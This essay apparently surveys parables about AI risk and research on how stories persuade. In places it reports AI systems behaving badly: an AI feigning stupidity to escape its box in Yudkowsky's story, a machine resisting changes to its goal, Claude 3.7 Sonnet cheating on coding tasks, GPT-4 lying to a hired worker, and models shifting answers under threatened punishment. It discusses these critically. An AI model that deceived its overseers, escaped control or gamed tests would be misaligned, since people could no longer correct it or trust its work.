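Russell's favourite parable is the Greek myth of King Midas, who wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold and then finds he cannot eat. Russell uses it to argue that a machine could destroy humanity by skilfully pursuing the wrong objective. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he quotes Wiener's warning and dismisses films in which a computer spontaneously turns evil. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly.

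Midas suffers because the god treats his request as final, and Russell thinks engineers should not build machines that do the same. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) describes Russell's proposal for a robot whose only purpose is to make a person happy. The robot does not know what she wants, so it treats what she says and does as evidence. Russell says such a robot would have asked Midas whether he meant his wish to include his food, drink and relatives.

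The same uncertainty could give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose it estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing her 20. If it goes ahead, she gains 4 points on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If it tells her the plan first, and she stops the robot only when the plan would hurt her, she gains 8 on average. A robot that was certain of its plan would expect no benefit from asking. This works only if she is a good judge of the plan and the robot's goal is to serve her interests.

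Yudkowsky's pump also has an emergency button, but the button makes things worse. The pump rates any press as a terrible outcome, so it favours futures in which the button is never pressed, and a burning beam falls on you as you reach for it. Russell's robot would instead treat your attempt to press the button as evidence about what you want.

In Ovid's version of the myth, the god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river. Midas can undo his foolish wish because he lives long enough to regret it. Wiener wanted the handle in the car to preserve that same chance.

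### A genie that understands

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that usually did what people meant even when they worded a request badly. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) claims that this should have made Yudkowsky and his colleagues more optimistic. Barnett recalls a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI about the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as the apprentice, tries to get a cauldron filled and floods the room. Soares called it "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail so badly at that task.

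MIRI answered that understanding had never been the hard part, because a genie may know exactly what you want and not care. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to his wish story saying that the pump in it was not an AI. He had meant to show how complicated human values are, which affects how hard it is to make a machine want the right things, and not to claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand those values.

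Barnett had already granted that MIRI never expected AI to lack such understanding. He claimed that people could use GPT-4 to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones fairly reliably, and that MIRI had once thought even such judgments would be hard to get into a usable form.

Yudkowsky is right about his own story, since a device without a mind can't show what a mind would misunderstand. But Soares's cauldron leads readers to expect that a machine will misread a simple request, and for everyday tasks that expectation now looks wrong. Barnett's evidence doesn't settle whether a system that understands a request will act on it when something else in its training pushes it to act differently. Russell's uncertain robot doesn't settle that either, because he assumes that it already cares about the person it serves.

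### Humans in the box

Yudkowsky wrote another story, *That Alien Message* (2008), to attack the idea that all these dangers can be avoided by locking the machine in a computer with no way to act on the world. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in code, sending a new picture every ten years. Scientists slowly deduce the physics of the senders' universe and realise that they are living in a simulation run by slow and rather stupid aliens. Humanity pretends to be stupid too, persuades the aliens to give it internet access, and tricks one of them into mixing chemicals that grow into tiny machines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years on Earth.

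The story puts the reader in the AI's position, so even someone who thinks an AI locked in a computer would be safe ends up hoping the prisoners escape. It also conveys an AI's speed well, because the humans in the story think about 60 billion times faster than their captors.

Yudkowsky assumes, without saying so, that the pictures contain enough evidence for clever people to work out the rest. He says outright that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame. A computational physicist disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that in ten seconds each would move about a millionth of a millimetre, and a breeze would move them far more. Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a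 160-kilogram ball and shield it from the air to measure such a force. The physicist also reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made without Newton's or Einstein's theory.

A commenter replied that Einstein's equations might look about as simple to a superintelligence as Newton's, and would then be among its first guesses. This is a reasonable defence, because Yudkowsky had claimed only that the superintelligence would be considering the theory as a hypothesis. But building anything requires knowing which hypothesis is true, and that usually takes an experiment.

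The objection is weaker against the escape, because by then the humans are reading the aliens' physics papers and using their laboratories. The humans' success depends on nobody noticing the messages to those laboratories, and nobody notices because Yudkowsky wrote the aliens that way. A reader could reasonably conclude that laboratories should check who places orders and what they order.

### The sparrows

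Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with "The Unfinished Fable of the Sparrows". Some sparrows, tired from building nests, decide that life would be easier with an owl to help them, and set off to find an egg or an abandoned chick. A one-eyed sparrow named Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. An elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they should start with that. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame owls, and Bostrom says nobody knows how the story ends.

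Bostrom uses the fable to argue that people should learn to control a superintelligence before they build one. His argument does not depend on AI being hostile, though a reader may think it does because owls eat sparrows. The paperclip maker harms people without hostility, by using up what they live on. The argument does depend on the premise that the owl will outgrow the flock before the flock has learned to manage it.

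The elder looks less foolish when the sparrows who stay behind discover that it is extremely hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on. AI researchers were in much the same position when Bostrom wrote the fable. They have since been able to practise on a long series of increasingly capable language models. The dispute is now largely about whether what they learn from these models will still work on much more capable ones.

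### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill every human being as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

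They make much of this case through stories. Every chapter opens with a parable, according to Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, whose author, Andrew Miller, replies with one of his own. In a chapter on AI's motives, two aliens look down on Earth and talk. Then, in a series of short scenes, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Mink, to illustrate how a machine's preferences can differ from what its makers intended. One of the book's three parts is entirely about an AI called Sable that turns on humanity.

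The choice makes sense for their audience. In *More Was Possible*, a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Collier points out that they were writing for people who had not read millions of words about AI safety. Such readers can judge a story about aliens without knowing how neural network training works. The story of Sable also shows how a computer program could kill people, which newcomers ask about.

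The sharpest attack came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that the chapter on motives has some 2,200 words of fiction and practically no research. They call the method closer to theology than to science because it makes no predictions testable on today's systems.

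They also dispute the analogy between evolution and AI training that the book relies on. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would love ice cream, and that nobody can predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns during its life, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think raising a child is a better comparison, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

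This difference matters to the conclusion because it gives developers much finer control than evolution had, though that may still not be enough. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list real failures, including regular cheating on coding tasks by a model called Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though its makers had adjusted every connection in it. Barnett and colleagues reply that all the listed failures are recognisably human and so do not suggest alien motives. That is a fair answer to the claim that an AI's motives would be alien, but a powerful AI with ordinary human vices might still be dangerous.

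The appendix also has a fable about people who try to enslave dragons. It makes little difference whether the dragons grow up slowly or quickly, because the adults will burn their masters either way. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. They point to the models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became much easier to control as OpenAI released them, found problems and fixed them. This is evidence that people can learn from early, weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that it comes only from systems too weak to win a fight, an argument the fable illustrates but does not strengthen.

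Critics of parables also use them. Barnett and coauthors imagine an office worker who brings in homemade cookies. He could be planning to poison everyone, but they say it would be silly to think so without specific evidence, and just as silly to suspect a friendly chatbot without it. They assume, without saying so, that we know chatbots as well as we know colleagues. But people have thousands of years of experience with others who share food, and only a few years of experience with language models.

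Clara Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, thinks the argument depends on AI becoming superhuman very suddenly, so that engineers get only one try, and that the book hardly defends this. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario with dated events from the same year, describes several competing AIs growing more powerful over years. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not need a sudden jump. She also found the book "selectively permeable to evidence", using facts about real systems only when they help its case. She quotes a passage saying that an AI would no more happen to make a world of flourishing people than we would happen to build houses with a prime number of stones. The comparison explains indifference well, but it assumes the disputed point, that the machine's goals have nothing to do with ours.

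Reviewers also disagreed about how well the book reads. One review quoted in Book Marks' *5 Reviews You Need to Read This Week* (2025) found its "absurdist fables too plentiful". The heading of The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls part of it "third-rate sci-fi". Transformer's *Book Review* thought it should be a wake-up call but regretted that it was "such a chore to read". The bloggers Scott Alexander and Zvi Mowshowitz recommended it to general readers, though both were less certain than its authors. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that all that matters about such a book is whether it is correct.

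An experiment prompted Miller to repost his review with an update. Some models gave positive judgements about 74% of the time, but only 3% of the time when told that positive judgements would bring "punishment". He took this as a first sign that the models act on what they expect to happen to them.

### Cats, emus and companies

Sceptics have told stories of their own. In "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking was far cleverer than the cat but could not have forced it in. Cegłowski also recalled that in 1932 Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to stop emus from ruining farmers' crops.

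Both stories are good replies to anyone who thinks intelligence automatically brings power. But Hawking could have asked an assistant to pick up the cat, and an AI with money or a persuasive manner could find assistants too. The emus are a real example, the kind Aristotle preferred, but they are only one example, and people have wiped out many other bird species, some unintentionally.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the paperclip parable to criticize the people who feared such a machine. In a 2017 essay he discussed Elon Musk's version, in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technology companies are the ones that pursue one goal without caring about the damage. He thought their owners had imagined a superintelligence that behaved as they did because they could not imagine anything but unrestrained capitalism.

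Chiang may be right about where the fear comes from, but the fear could still be well founded. His comparison also helps the other side. If a company can harm millions of people by pursuing profit while its employees understand what the public would prefer, then a badly chosen goal is dangerous in practice, and understanding what people want does not remove the danger. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that companies are not superintelligences, because they are too loosely organised to be a single mind and do many things worse than one person can. Governments can also fine or break up a company. The comparison therefore suggests that the outcome depends on whether somebody stronger can step in.

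The psychologist Steven Pinker puts fears of AI in a long line of cautionary tales that includes Pandora, Faust, Frankenstein and the Y2K bug. He says that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This is a strong objection to films about robots that want to rule, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, which Bostrom invented partly to warn readers against expecting human motives in machines. His machine resists any change to its goal only because a change would mean fewer paperclips.

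Stories about real AI systems need checking too. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes how the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a human worker online to solve a CAPTCHA and had lied to the worker about being blind. The article calls his account "wildly misleading" and refers readers to the researchers' transcripts. The sparrow parable can't be checked this way because it is invented, but Harari was reporting an experiment, so his listeners were entitled to an accurate account.

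### Fables to order

By 2023 people worried about AI were asking for new parables. LessWrong's index of parables and fables lists 53 posts. *The Perfect Meta Wish*, a story about two brothers and a genie, was an entry in a creative writing contest on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Rational Animations adapted some of Yudkowsky's stories, including the one about the burning building, in its animated film *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023).

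The most deliberate attempt began with a forum post called *AI Fables* (2023). Its author, a fiction writer, wanted short stories that people could tell around a fire on a winter's night, each with a lesson about AI. He called himself "allergic to propaganda" and hoped to teach ideas that would help readers reach their own conclusions. He thought stories of genies and golems already covered machines that do what we say and not what we mean. He especially wanted a fable about a machine that comes out of training with a goal other than the one it was trained on. Damon Sasi, who had helped develop the idea, wrote that he was considering a writing competition, and the AI Fables contest followed that year.

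One commenter, who had written genie stories himself, now advised against using them. He wrote that they had made sense when it seemed that programmers would choose an AI's goals, but that with present methods nobody can give a superintelligence a particular goal. Another disagreed, arguing that people may yet learn how to do so and will then need to word the goal well. Several replies still used genies, golems and King Midas.

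Someone also linked to what he called a great AI fable, a news report that a drone in a US Air Force simulation had killed its operator because he kept stopping it from attacking its targets. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment. The story had spread around the world as news because he hadn't presented it as hypothetical.

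### Recruits

Yudkowsky's most widely read fiction, the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, is hardly about AI. He published it online between 2010 and 2015. In it, Harry grows up with a scientist for an adoptive father and tests magic by experiment. Many readers went on to LessWrong, where they found Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and his warnings about superintelligence. Some members said in forum surveys that they had found LessWrong through the novel.

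Such answers show that the novel brought people to the forum, but not how many would have come anyway, through a friend or a search engine. They also leave out everyone who enjoyed the story and never visited. They don't show that fiction persuaded anybody about AI, since these readers had yet to read the essays. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* says the novel inspired Caroline Ellison, who ran a trading firm at the centre of a cryptocurrency fraud, and an activist called Ziz, whose followers are accused of several killings, but these two cases are weak evidence of how it affected other readers.

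Some of the people Yudkowsky influenced did the opposite of what he wanted. He helped introduce the founders of Google DeepMind to their first funder. The Spectator Australia reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start the company. Transformer suggests that his warnings about the power of AI were intoxicating as well as alarming. His readers could accept that a superintelligence was possible and would change everything, and conclude that they should be the ones to build it.

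## What experiments show about persuasion by stories, 2000 to 2026

Yudkowsky's readers chose to read his novel, whereas psychologists in experiments decide at random who gets a story. Most of these experiments are about health or prejudice rather than technology, but they test whether stories can change minds, which everyone who writes a fable about dragons or owls has to assume.

### A murder at the mall

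In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) gave 97 students a nine-page story called "Murder at the Mall". In it, a college student takes her little sister to a mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs the child to death. The story is true and comes from Sherwin Nuland's bestseller *How We Die*. Some students read it laid out like a newspaper report, and others as a short story in a literary magazine.

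Afterwards the students rated 15 statements on a seven-point scale, including "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it" and "I found my mind wandering", which counted against absorption. Totals could run from 15 to 105, and Green and Brock divided the students at the middle score, 72. The more absorbed group thought stabbings were more common and wanted tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, in each case by about 0.4 standard deviations (SD). An SD is the usual spread of answers in a group. If the SD of men's heights is 7 centimetres, 0.4 SD is a little under 3 centimetres. The stabbings result only just met the usual standard for ruling out chance and the patients result just missed it, but both clearly met it when Green and Brock pooled three experiments with the same story.

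Students responded almost the same way whether they thought they were reading fact or fiction. Among those who remembered the label correctly, the fiction readers thought violence slightly more likely. If that is typical, Carson's admission that her poisoned town did not exist probably did little to weaken the story's effect.

All 97 students read about the murder, so this comparison can't show that the story changed anyone's views. People who already feared violence might have found it more gripping. Green and Brock tested that possibility by asking 50 students for their views five to nine weeks before the students read the story, and found that those views did not predict who became absorbed. In another experiment, with 258 people and a different story, they used instructions to make some readers less absorbed, and those readers agreed less with what the story implied. This is better evidence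 that absorption matters, though such instructions may also change how much of a story people take in.

### How absorption might change a belief

Green and Brock's theory of transportation, their word for this absorption, explains the change roughly as follows:

1. A reader becomes absorbed. She concentrates on the story, pictures its scenes and feels something about them.
2. While absorbed, she thinks less about facts outside the story, including any that contradict it, so she raises fewer objections.
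3. The events begin to feel like her own experience, and she grows fond of some of the characters and cares what happens to them.
4. When she stops reading, some of her beliefs have moved towards those the story implies.

The story does not have to state these beliefs. Nuland was explaining what happens in a body as it dies and did not argue that malls are dangerous.

The second step is the hardest to observe. Green and Brock asked students to list their thoughts while reading, the usual way to count objections to an argument. The students wrote things like "Horrifying" and "The sister will be emotionally scarred for life", which were neither for nor against any belief about psychiatric patients. In a later experiment with 69 people, the more absorbed readers found fewer false notes in the story. That fits the theory, but noticing a false note may also stop a reader from being absorbed.

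*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of Entertainment-Education interventions* (Doré, Rebitschek and colleagues, 2025) describes one of several rival explanations, social cognitive theory, which guided the first health campaigns to use soap operas. According to the theory, people learn by copying others, and a character who succeeds at something gives viewers a model and the confidence to try it. In a related account that is closer to Green and Brock's, the extended elaboration likelihood model, viewers argue less with a message in a drama because they don't expect anyone to try to persuade them.

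Walsh, Vaida and colleagues (2023), in *Stories in Action*, add that stories supply causal models, or accounts of what leads to what. Someone who has read *The Cobra Event* can describe how one scientist might infect a city, and may find the danger more believable because they can think through the steps. If stories persuade this way, a clear but dull story could work nearly as well as a gripping one.

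Walsh and colleagues also describe a case that suits the copying theory. Between 1970 and 1991 the number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 5.8 to 2.9, while the television network Globo spread across the country. Most of the younger women in its soap operas had no children. Economists compared areas with and without Globo's signal and estimated that the soap operas lowered births by about 7%. Globo did not choose areas at random, so something else about them could explain part of the difference. But parents did pay attention to the soap operas, since about a third of children in areas with the signal had the names of characters, compared with less than a tenth elsewhere.

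Copying explains much less about how warning tales affect people. Nobody in *The Day After* prevents the nuclear war, so viewers had nobody to copy. That may be one reason they came away more worried but didn't change their view of the nuclear freeze.

### Stories against silence

A single experiment uses one story and one set of people, so researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis, which calculates an average effect and usually gives more weight to the more precise studies. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined experiments that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one. On a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between receiving a story and agreeing with it was 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes and 0.17 for intentions. For two groups of equal size, a correlation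 r equals a difference of 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations, so these effects are 0.35 to 0.39 standard deviations. The correlation for behaviour was higher, at 0.23, but it came from only five studies with 978 people.

The largest collection so far gives a somewhat smaller effect. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, gathered 77 experimental comparisons testing the effects of films, television series and radio dramas, with 24,380 participants. In the 63 that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one, the average effect was 0.236 standard deviations. The effect was 0.276 on attitudes, 0.316 on beliefs and 0.21 on behaviour. Stories made to entertain worked as well as stories made to educate.

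With an effect of 0.236 SD, a randomly chosen person who saw a story has about a 57% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, compared with 50% if the story had no effect. This calculation assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the effect is d SDs, the difference between the two people's scores averages d, with an SD of √2 because both scores vary. The chance that the viewer scores higher is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For d = 0.236, this is Φ(0.167), or about 57%.

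This does not mean that 57% of viewers changed their minds. Most of the difference between any two people's views comes from things other than the story. But a small shift can matter in a close vote. If a population were evenly split on a proposal, moving everyone by 0.236 SD would raise support from 50% to about 59%.

An effect that size is unlikely outside a laboratory. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.322 SD in laboratory experiments but only 0.112 SD in field experiments, where people mostly watched or listened in more ordinary surroundings, and the uncertainty range for the field figure includes zero. At 0.112 SD, the viewer would score higher than the non-viewer about 53% of the time. People at home can talk over a film or switch it off, which students in a laboratory can't do. Doré and colleagues mention an earlier review that found the opposite, and suggest that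 people may become more absorbed at home. But that review included mostly observational studies, so Rahmani and colleagues' figures are the better guide.

The effects last for a while. In Rahmani and colleagues' collection, studies that measured people immediately found an effect of 0.268 SD, and those that waited more than a day found 0.199 SD, a difference that could be chance. But these were different studies with different stories. Almost all the studies that measured the same people soon after the story and again much later found that the effect shrank, although in some of them part of it remained after more than a year. Green and Appel (2024), in a review of research on transportation, say that stories change people "at least temporarily".

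Few experiments have tested whether stories make people consider an issue more important, though this effect seems to matter in the history of technology. *WarGames*, for example, made computer security a concern for Reagan, whatever he had thought of it before. Rahmani and colleagues found only four studies that measured this effect. The average was positive, at 0.163 SD, but with so few studies it could be due to chance.

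### Stories against arguments

Suppose 40 people in 100 support stockpiling vaccines before hearing anything about it. After a short film about an epidemic, 50 do. If they instead hear a plain talk with the same facts, 49 do. The film is then ten points better than silence and one point better than the talk. An official deciding whether to say anything needs the ten-point figure, and an official choosing between a film and a talk needs the one-point figure. People who praise the power of stories often cite evidence that stories persuade better than silence as if it showed that they persuade better than a plain talk.

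A meta-analysis by Doré and colleagues found that the measured effect of stories depends heavily on what they are compared with. It combined 39 studies of entertainment-education, which puts health advice into soap operas, comics, plays and similar popular forms. The effect was 0.60 SD when the comparison group received nothing, but 0.19 SD when it received something else, such as plain information. The overall average of 0.28 SD depends on excluding one outlier, a study in which the story did far worse than what it was compared with. Including that study lowers the average to 0.15 SD, which could be due to chance. A statistical test also suggested that the published studies might not be a fair sample of all the studies carried out.

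The advantage of stories nearly disappears when they are compared with messages on the same subject that don't tell a story. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, found a correlation of only 0.063 between using a story and persuasion, or about 0.13 SD, and no significant effect for printed stories. Rahmani and colleagues examined 14 such comparisons and found no significant difference for any outcome. Their best estimate for attitudes favoured stories by a large margin, 0.444 SD, but the uncertainty interval ran from −0.541 to 1.429, so it is very weak evidence either way.

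*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 people. Each meta-analysis examined one choice a persuader might face, such as whether to use humour or a stronger threat. The typical choice made a difference equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. For stories compared with other messages, the figure was 0.067, based on the same data as the 25-study meta-analysis.

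They also asked how far a persuader can rely on such averages. A confidence interval shows where the average probably lies, while a prediction interval shows where the effect in the next similar study is likely to fall and is usually much wider. For stories, the prediction interval ran from −0.107 to 0.237. If effects follow a bell curve, the plain message would do better than the story in about one case in five. Vivid messages had a higher average advantage over dull ones, at 0.150, but the interval ran from −0.168 to 0.440. Metaphors had an average of 0.070 and were no more dependable. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative effects, and taking account of the audience or the medium hardly narrowed it.

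One of the two exceptions was giving more evidence instead of less, which had an average of 0.225 and an interval entirely above zero. An author might therefore do better to add another case than to make the existing one more colourful.

O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that a small difference in persuasiveness between messages does not mean the messages are weak, because a story and an argument can both be persuasive to about the same degree. They left Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis out of their review because it compares stories with no message. The table puts the main results on one scale.

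| Source | What the story was compared with | Effect in SD | Chance that a random person from the story group scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braddock and Dillard, attitudes | No message or an unrelated one | 0.39 | 61% |
| Rahmani and colleagues, all outcomes | No message or an unrelated one | 0.24 | 57% |
| Doré and colleagues | Nothing | 0.60 | 66% |
| Doré and colleagues | Some other activity or information | 0.19 | 55% |
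| O'Keefe and Hoeken | A message without a story | 0.13 | 54% |

Stories may still have a large advantage in attracting an audience, which these experiments can't measure because experimenters supply the audience, while campaigners have to find one. If a film and a report each move people by 0.1 SD, but 200,000 people watch the film and 2,000 read the report, the film has far more influence. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that reach is the main strength of narrative entertainment. Bostrom's dragon fable fits this view, since a cartoon version reached many people who would never have opened the *Journal of Medical Ethics*.

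### A robot butler and an unjust government

Few experimenters have used stories about technology. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film about an aging jewel thief with mild dementia who befriends his robot carer. Another 27 watched a film about a man who says he has invented a time machine. The two groups were equally absorbed.

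People who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such machines could do for old people. The difference was 1.00 point on a five-point scale straight after the film and 0.97 about two weeks later. But they were hardly more willing to use a robot themselves or get one for a relative. Those differences, 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, could easily be due to chance.

Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. The film gave people a clearer idea of robots. People with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own lives, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. Only the film was assigned at random, so the other links are correlations, and someone who already liked the idea of a robot carer might score high on all of these measures. The researchers suggest that a clearer picture could also have put some viewers off, which would explain why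 the overall effect was so small. With only 56 people, the experiment could easily have missed an average-sized effect.

The film's robot is friendly, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about human arrogance and a dangerous machine might have had the opposite effect. They also describe an experiment by David Rapp and others in which people used information from a fantastical story to answer questions about the real world, but less than they used information from a story set somewhere ordinary. A reader may therefore keep a fable about a dragon or a talking sparrow more separate from her other beliefs than a story about a murder at a mall in Ohio.

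The political scientists Jones and Paris (2018) tested the effects of dystopian fiction in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. They gave some people extracts from *The Hunger Games*, a series in which a rich capital city forces children from poor districts to fight to the death, and gave others no story. They then asked how far various actions would be justified against an unjust government, on a scale from 0 for never to 100 for always. Across three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 among people who had seen the extracts and 20 among those who had not. A similar series, *Divergent*, raised the average by about as much. Support for peaceful civil disobedience did not change, and neither did trust in politicians, which many people expect such fiction to damage.

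People who watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films did not become significantly more supportive of violent action, so violence on screen was not enough to produce this result. In the third experiment, Jones and Paris used news reports and footage of real protests in Thailand, where the government had used tear gas and water cannon on crowds. They write on the politics site Good Authority that these real events had little effect, and that the fiction raised support for violence by seven to eight points compared with the news.

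The third experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The *Hunger Games* group scored only about five points above the group that had seen nothing, which could be chance, and the researchers used a statistical test that makes it easier to find a difference in the direction they expected. The news reports also differed from the extracts in ways other than being true, since the Thai protests were far away, politically complicated and without a heroine.

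Even after *The Hunger Games*, the average answer on armed rebellion was much closer to "never" than to "always". Jones and Paris think it highly unlikely that such fiction by itself would lead anyone to break things. More general research on beliefs supports their view. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, report an average correlation of 0.17 between belief and behaviour, so differences in belief account for about 3% of the differences in what people do.

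Lee and Albarracín also report that the connection depends on the kind of belief. It is about 0.30 for beliefs about what an action will lead to, such as that a vaccine causes side effects, but only 0.12 for beliefs that something exists. A technician who reads a story about an infection that began with an unlocked freezer can lock her own, but she has no obvious next step if she learns only that dangerous viruses can be made in a laboratory.

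### The As-If Machine

Most participants in these experiments read or watched a story about somebody else. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built a program that helps people write stories about themselves. A participant first answers questions about her life. A language model then generates an event that could happen to her, its effects on her daily life and a plot based on them. She writes the story, and whenever she pauses, the program suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore. The program supplied most of the concrete detail, while the participants supplied the first-person point of view and the feelings.

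The first experiment, with 1,007 American adults, was about science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about having to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors and scientists. A second group read a professionally written vignette about a girl whose cancer was cured by an experimental treatment. A third group used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its vignette came from a NATO workshop.

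Writing their own story made people feel that the risk was closer to their lives than reading the vignette did, by 0.36 SD for science funding and 0.38 SD for satellites. The effect on policy attitudes was much less consistent, with an advantage over the vignette of 0.16 SD for science funding and 0.54 SD for satellites. A randomly chosen writer would therefore be more supportive than a randomly chosen reader about 55% of the time on science funding and 65% on satellites.

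On closeness, the program's advantage over unrelated writing was 0.80 SD for science funding and 0.90 SD for satellites. Subtracting its advantage over the vignettes gives the vignettes' own effect relative to unrelated writing, which was 0.44 and 0.52 SD. For policy attitudes, the same subtraction gives −0.06 and 0.13 SD. The professionally written vignettes therefore made both risks feel much closer but barely changed what people wanted the government to do.

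The program did much better on satellites, but the reason is unclear. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect there because the subject is less politically divisive. But they also replaced two questions about policy with seven sliders, which left more room for answers to change. The comparisons also do not test personal stories against impersonal ones with the same content. In the science experiment, the writers imagined a delay caused by funding cuts, while the readers learned about a cure.

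Among people who knew little about science funding, the program moved policy attitudes 0.32 standard deviations more than the vignette did, while among people who knew more, the difference was close to zero. This fits the contrast between Reagan's settled views on nuclear deterrence and his sudden interest in computer security. On satellites, familiarity mattered less, and the results were clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

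The results also conflict with a simple version of Green and Brock's theory. Writing a personal story did not absorb people more than the vignette did, except to the extent that it made the risk feel closer. In a statistical model of both experiments, closeness rather than absorption accounted for most of the link between the program and policy attitudes. This evidence has the same weakness as the indirect effect in the robot experiment. Researchers did not assign closeness at random, and people who already supported the policy may have been more inclined to see the risk as their own.

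A risk can feel close even if it is unlikely. The program accepts any scenario a researcher describes in a settings file, and one example from Ashkinaze and colleagues is a world where gravity stops working.

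## Experiments on stories about AI, 2016 to 2026

Experimenters have tested very little fiction about AI. Most experiments on AI risk use headlines, one-line messages or plain arguments, so their results apply to stories only indirectly. Experimenters have studied autonomous weapons the longest. These weapons select and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners for a ban call them killer robots, and their opponents complain that the name scares people by reminding them of films like *The Terminator*.

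### Killer robots

In November 2017, AI researchers and advocacy groups released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about cheap drones, no bigger than a bird, that fly up to a person's head and set off an explosive charge. In the film, armies build the drones, terrorists get hold of them, and mass killings follow around the world. Cussins (2017) reports in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Stuart Russell presented the film in Geneva during a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. At the end of the film, Russell warns that the technology already exists and that little time is left to act.

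The film depicts drones literally, so the dispute over it was about how likely its events were. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, called it "very much science fiction" and wrote that its slick production helped to hide "leaps of logic". CNAS (2017), the think tank where he worked, excerpted his article. Russell and others answered him point by point. In his second article, which CNAS (2018) also excerpted, Scharre wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because that also depends on politics and institutions. A film can show a drone that engineers could build, but the terrorists in this one succeed because the scriptwriters chose that outcome, which doesn't show that real terrorists would succeed. *The Cobra Event* had the same limit.

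Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the Geneva meeting, was sceptical, announcing that "the robots are not taking over the world", according to Digital Trends. Many experts, on the other hand, had favoured a ban long before they could have seen *Slaughterbots*. More than 20,000 researchers and others had signed an open letter on autonomous weapons in 2015, and over 130 heads of AI companies signed another in the summer of 2017. Nobody seems to have shown the film to a randomly chosen group and compared their views with those of people who had not seen it, so its effect on viewers is unknown.

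Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had already interviewed leading figures in the campaign and attended its main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016). She found that science fiction gave the campaigners a shared topic of conversation more than it caused their views. They also used it deliberately. In 2014, for example, Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, published a piece called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". Interviews are limited evidence about causes, though, because people often don't know where their opinions came from, and campaigners have good reason to cite the laws of war rather than a film.

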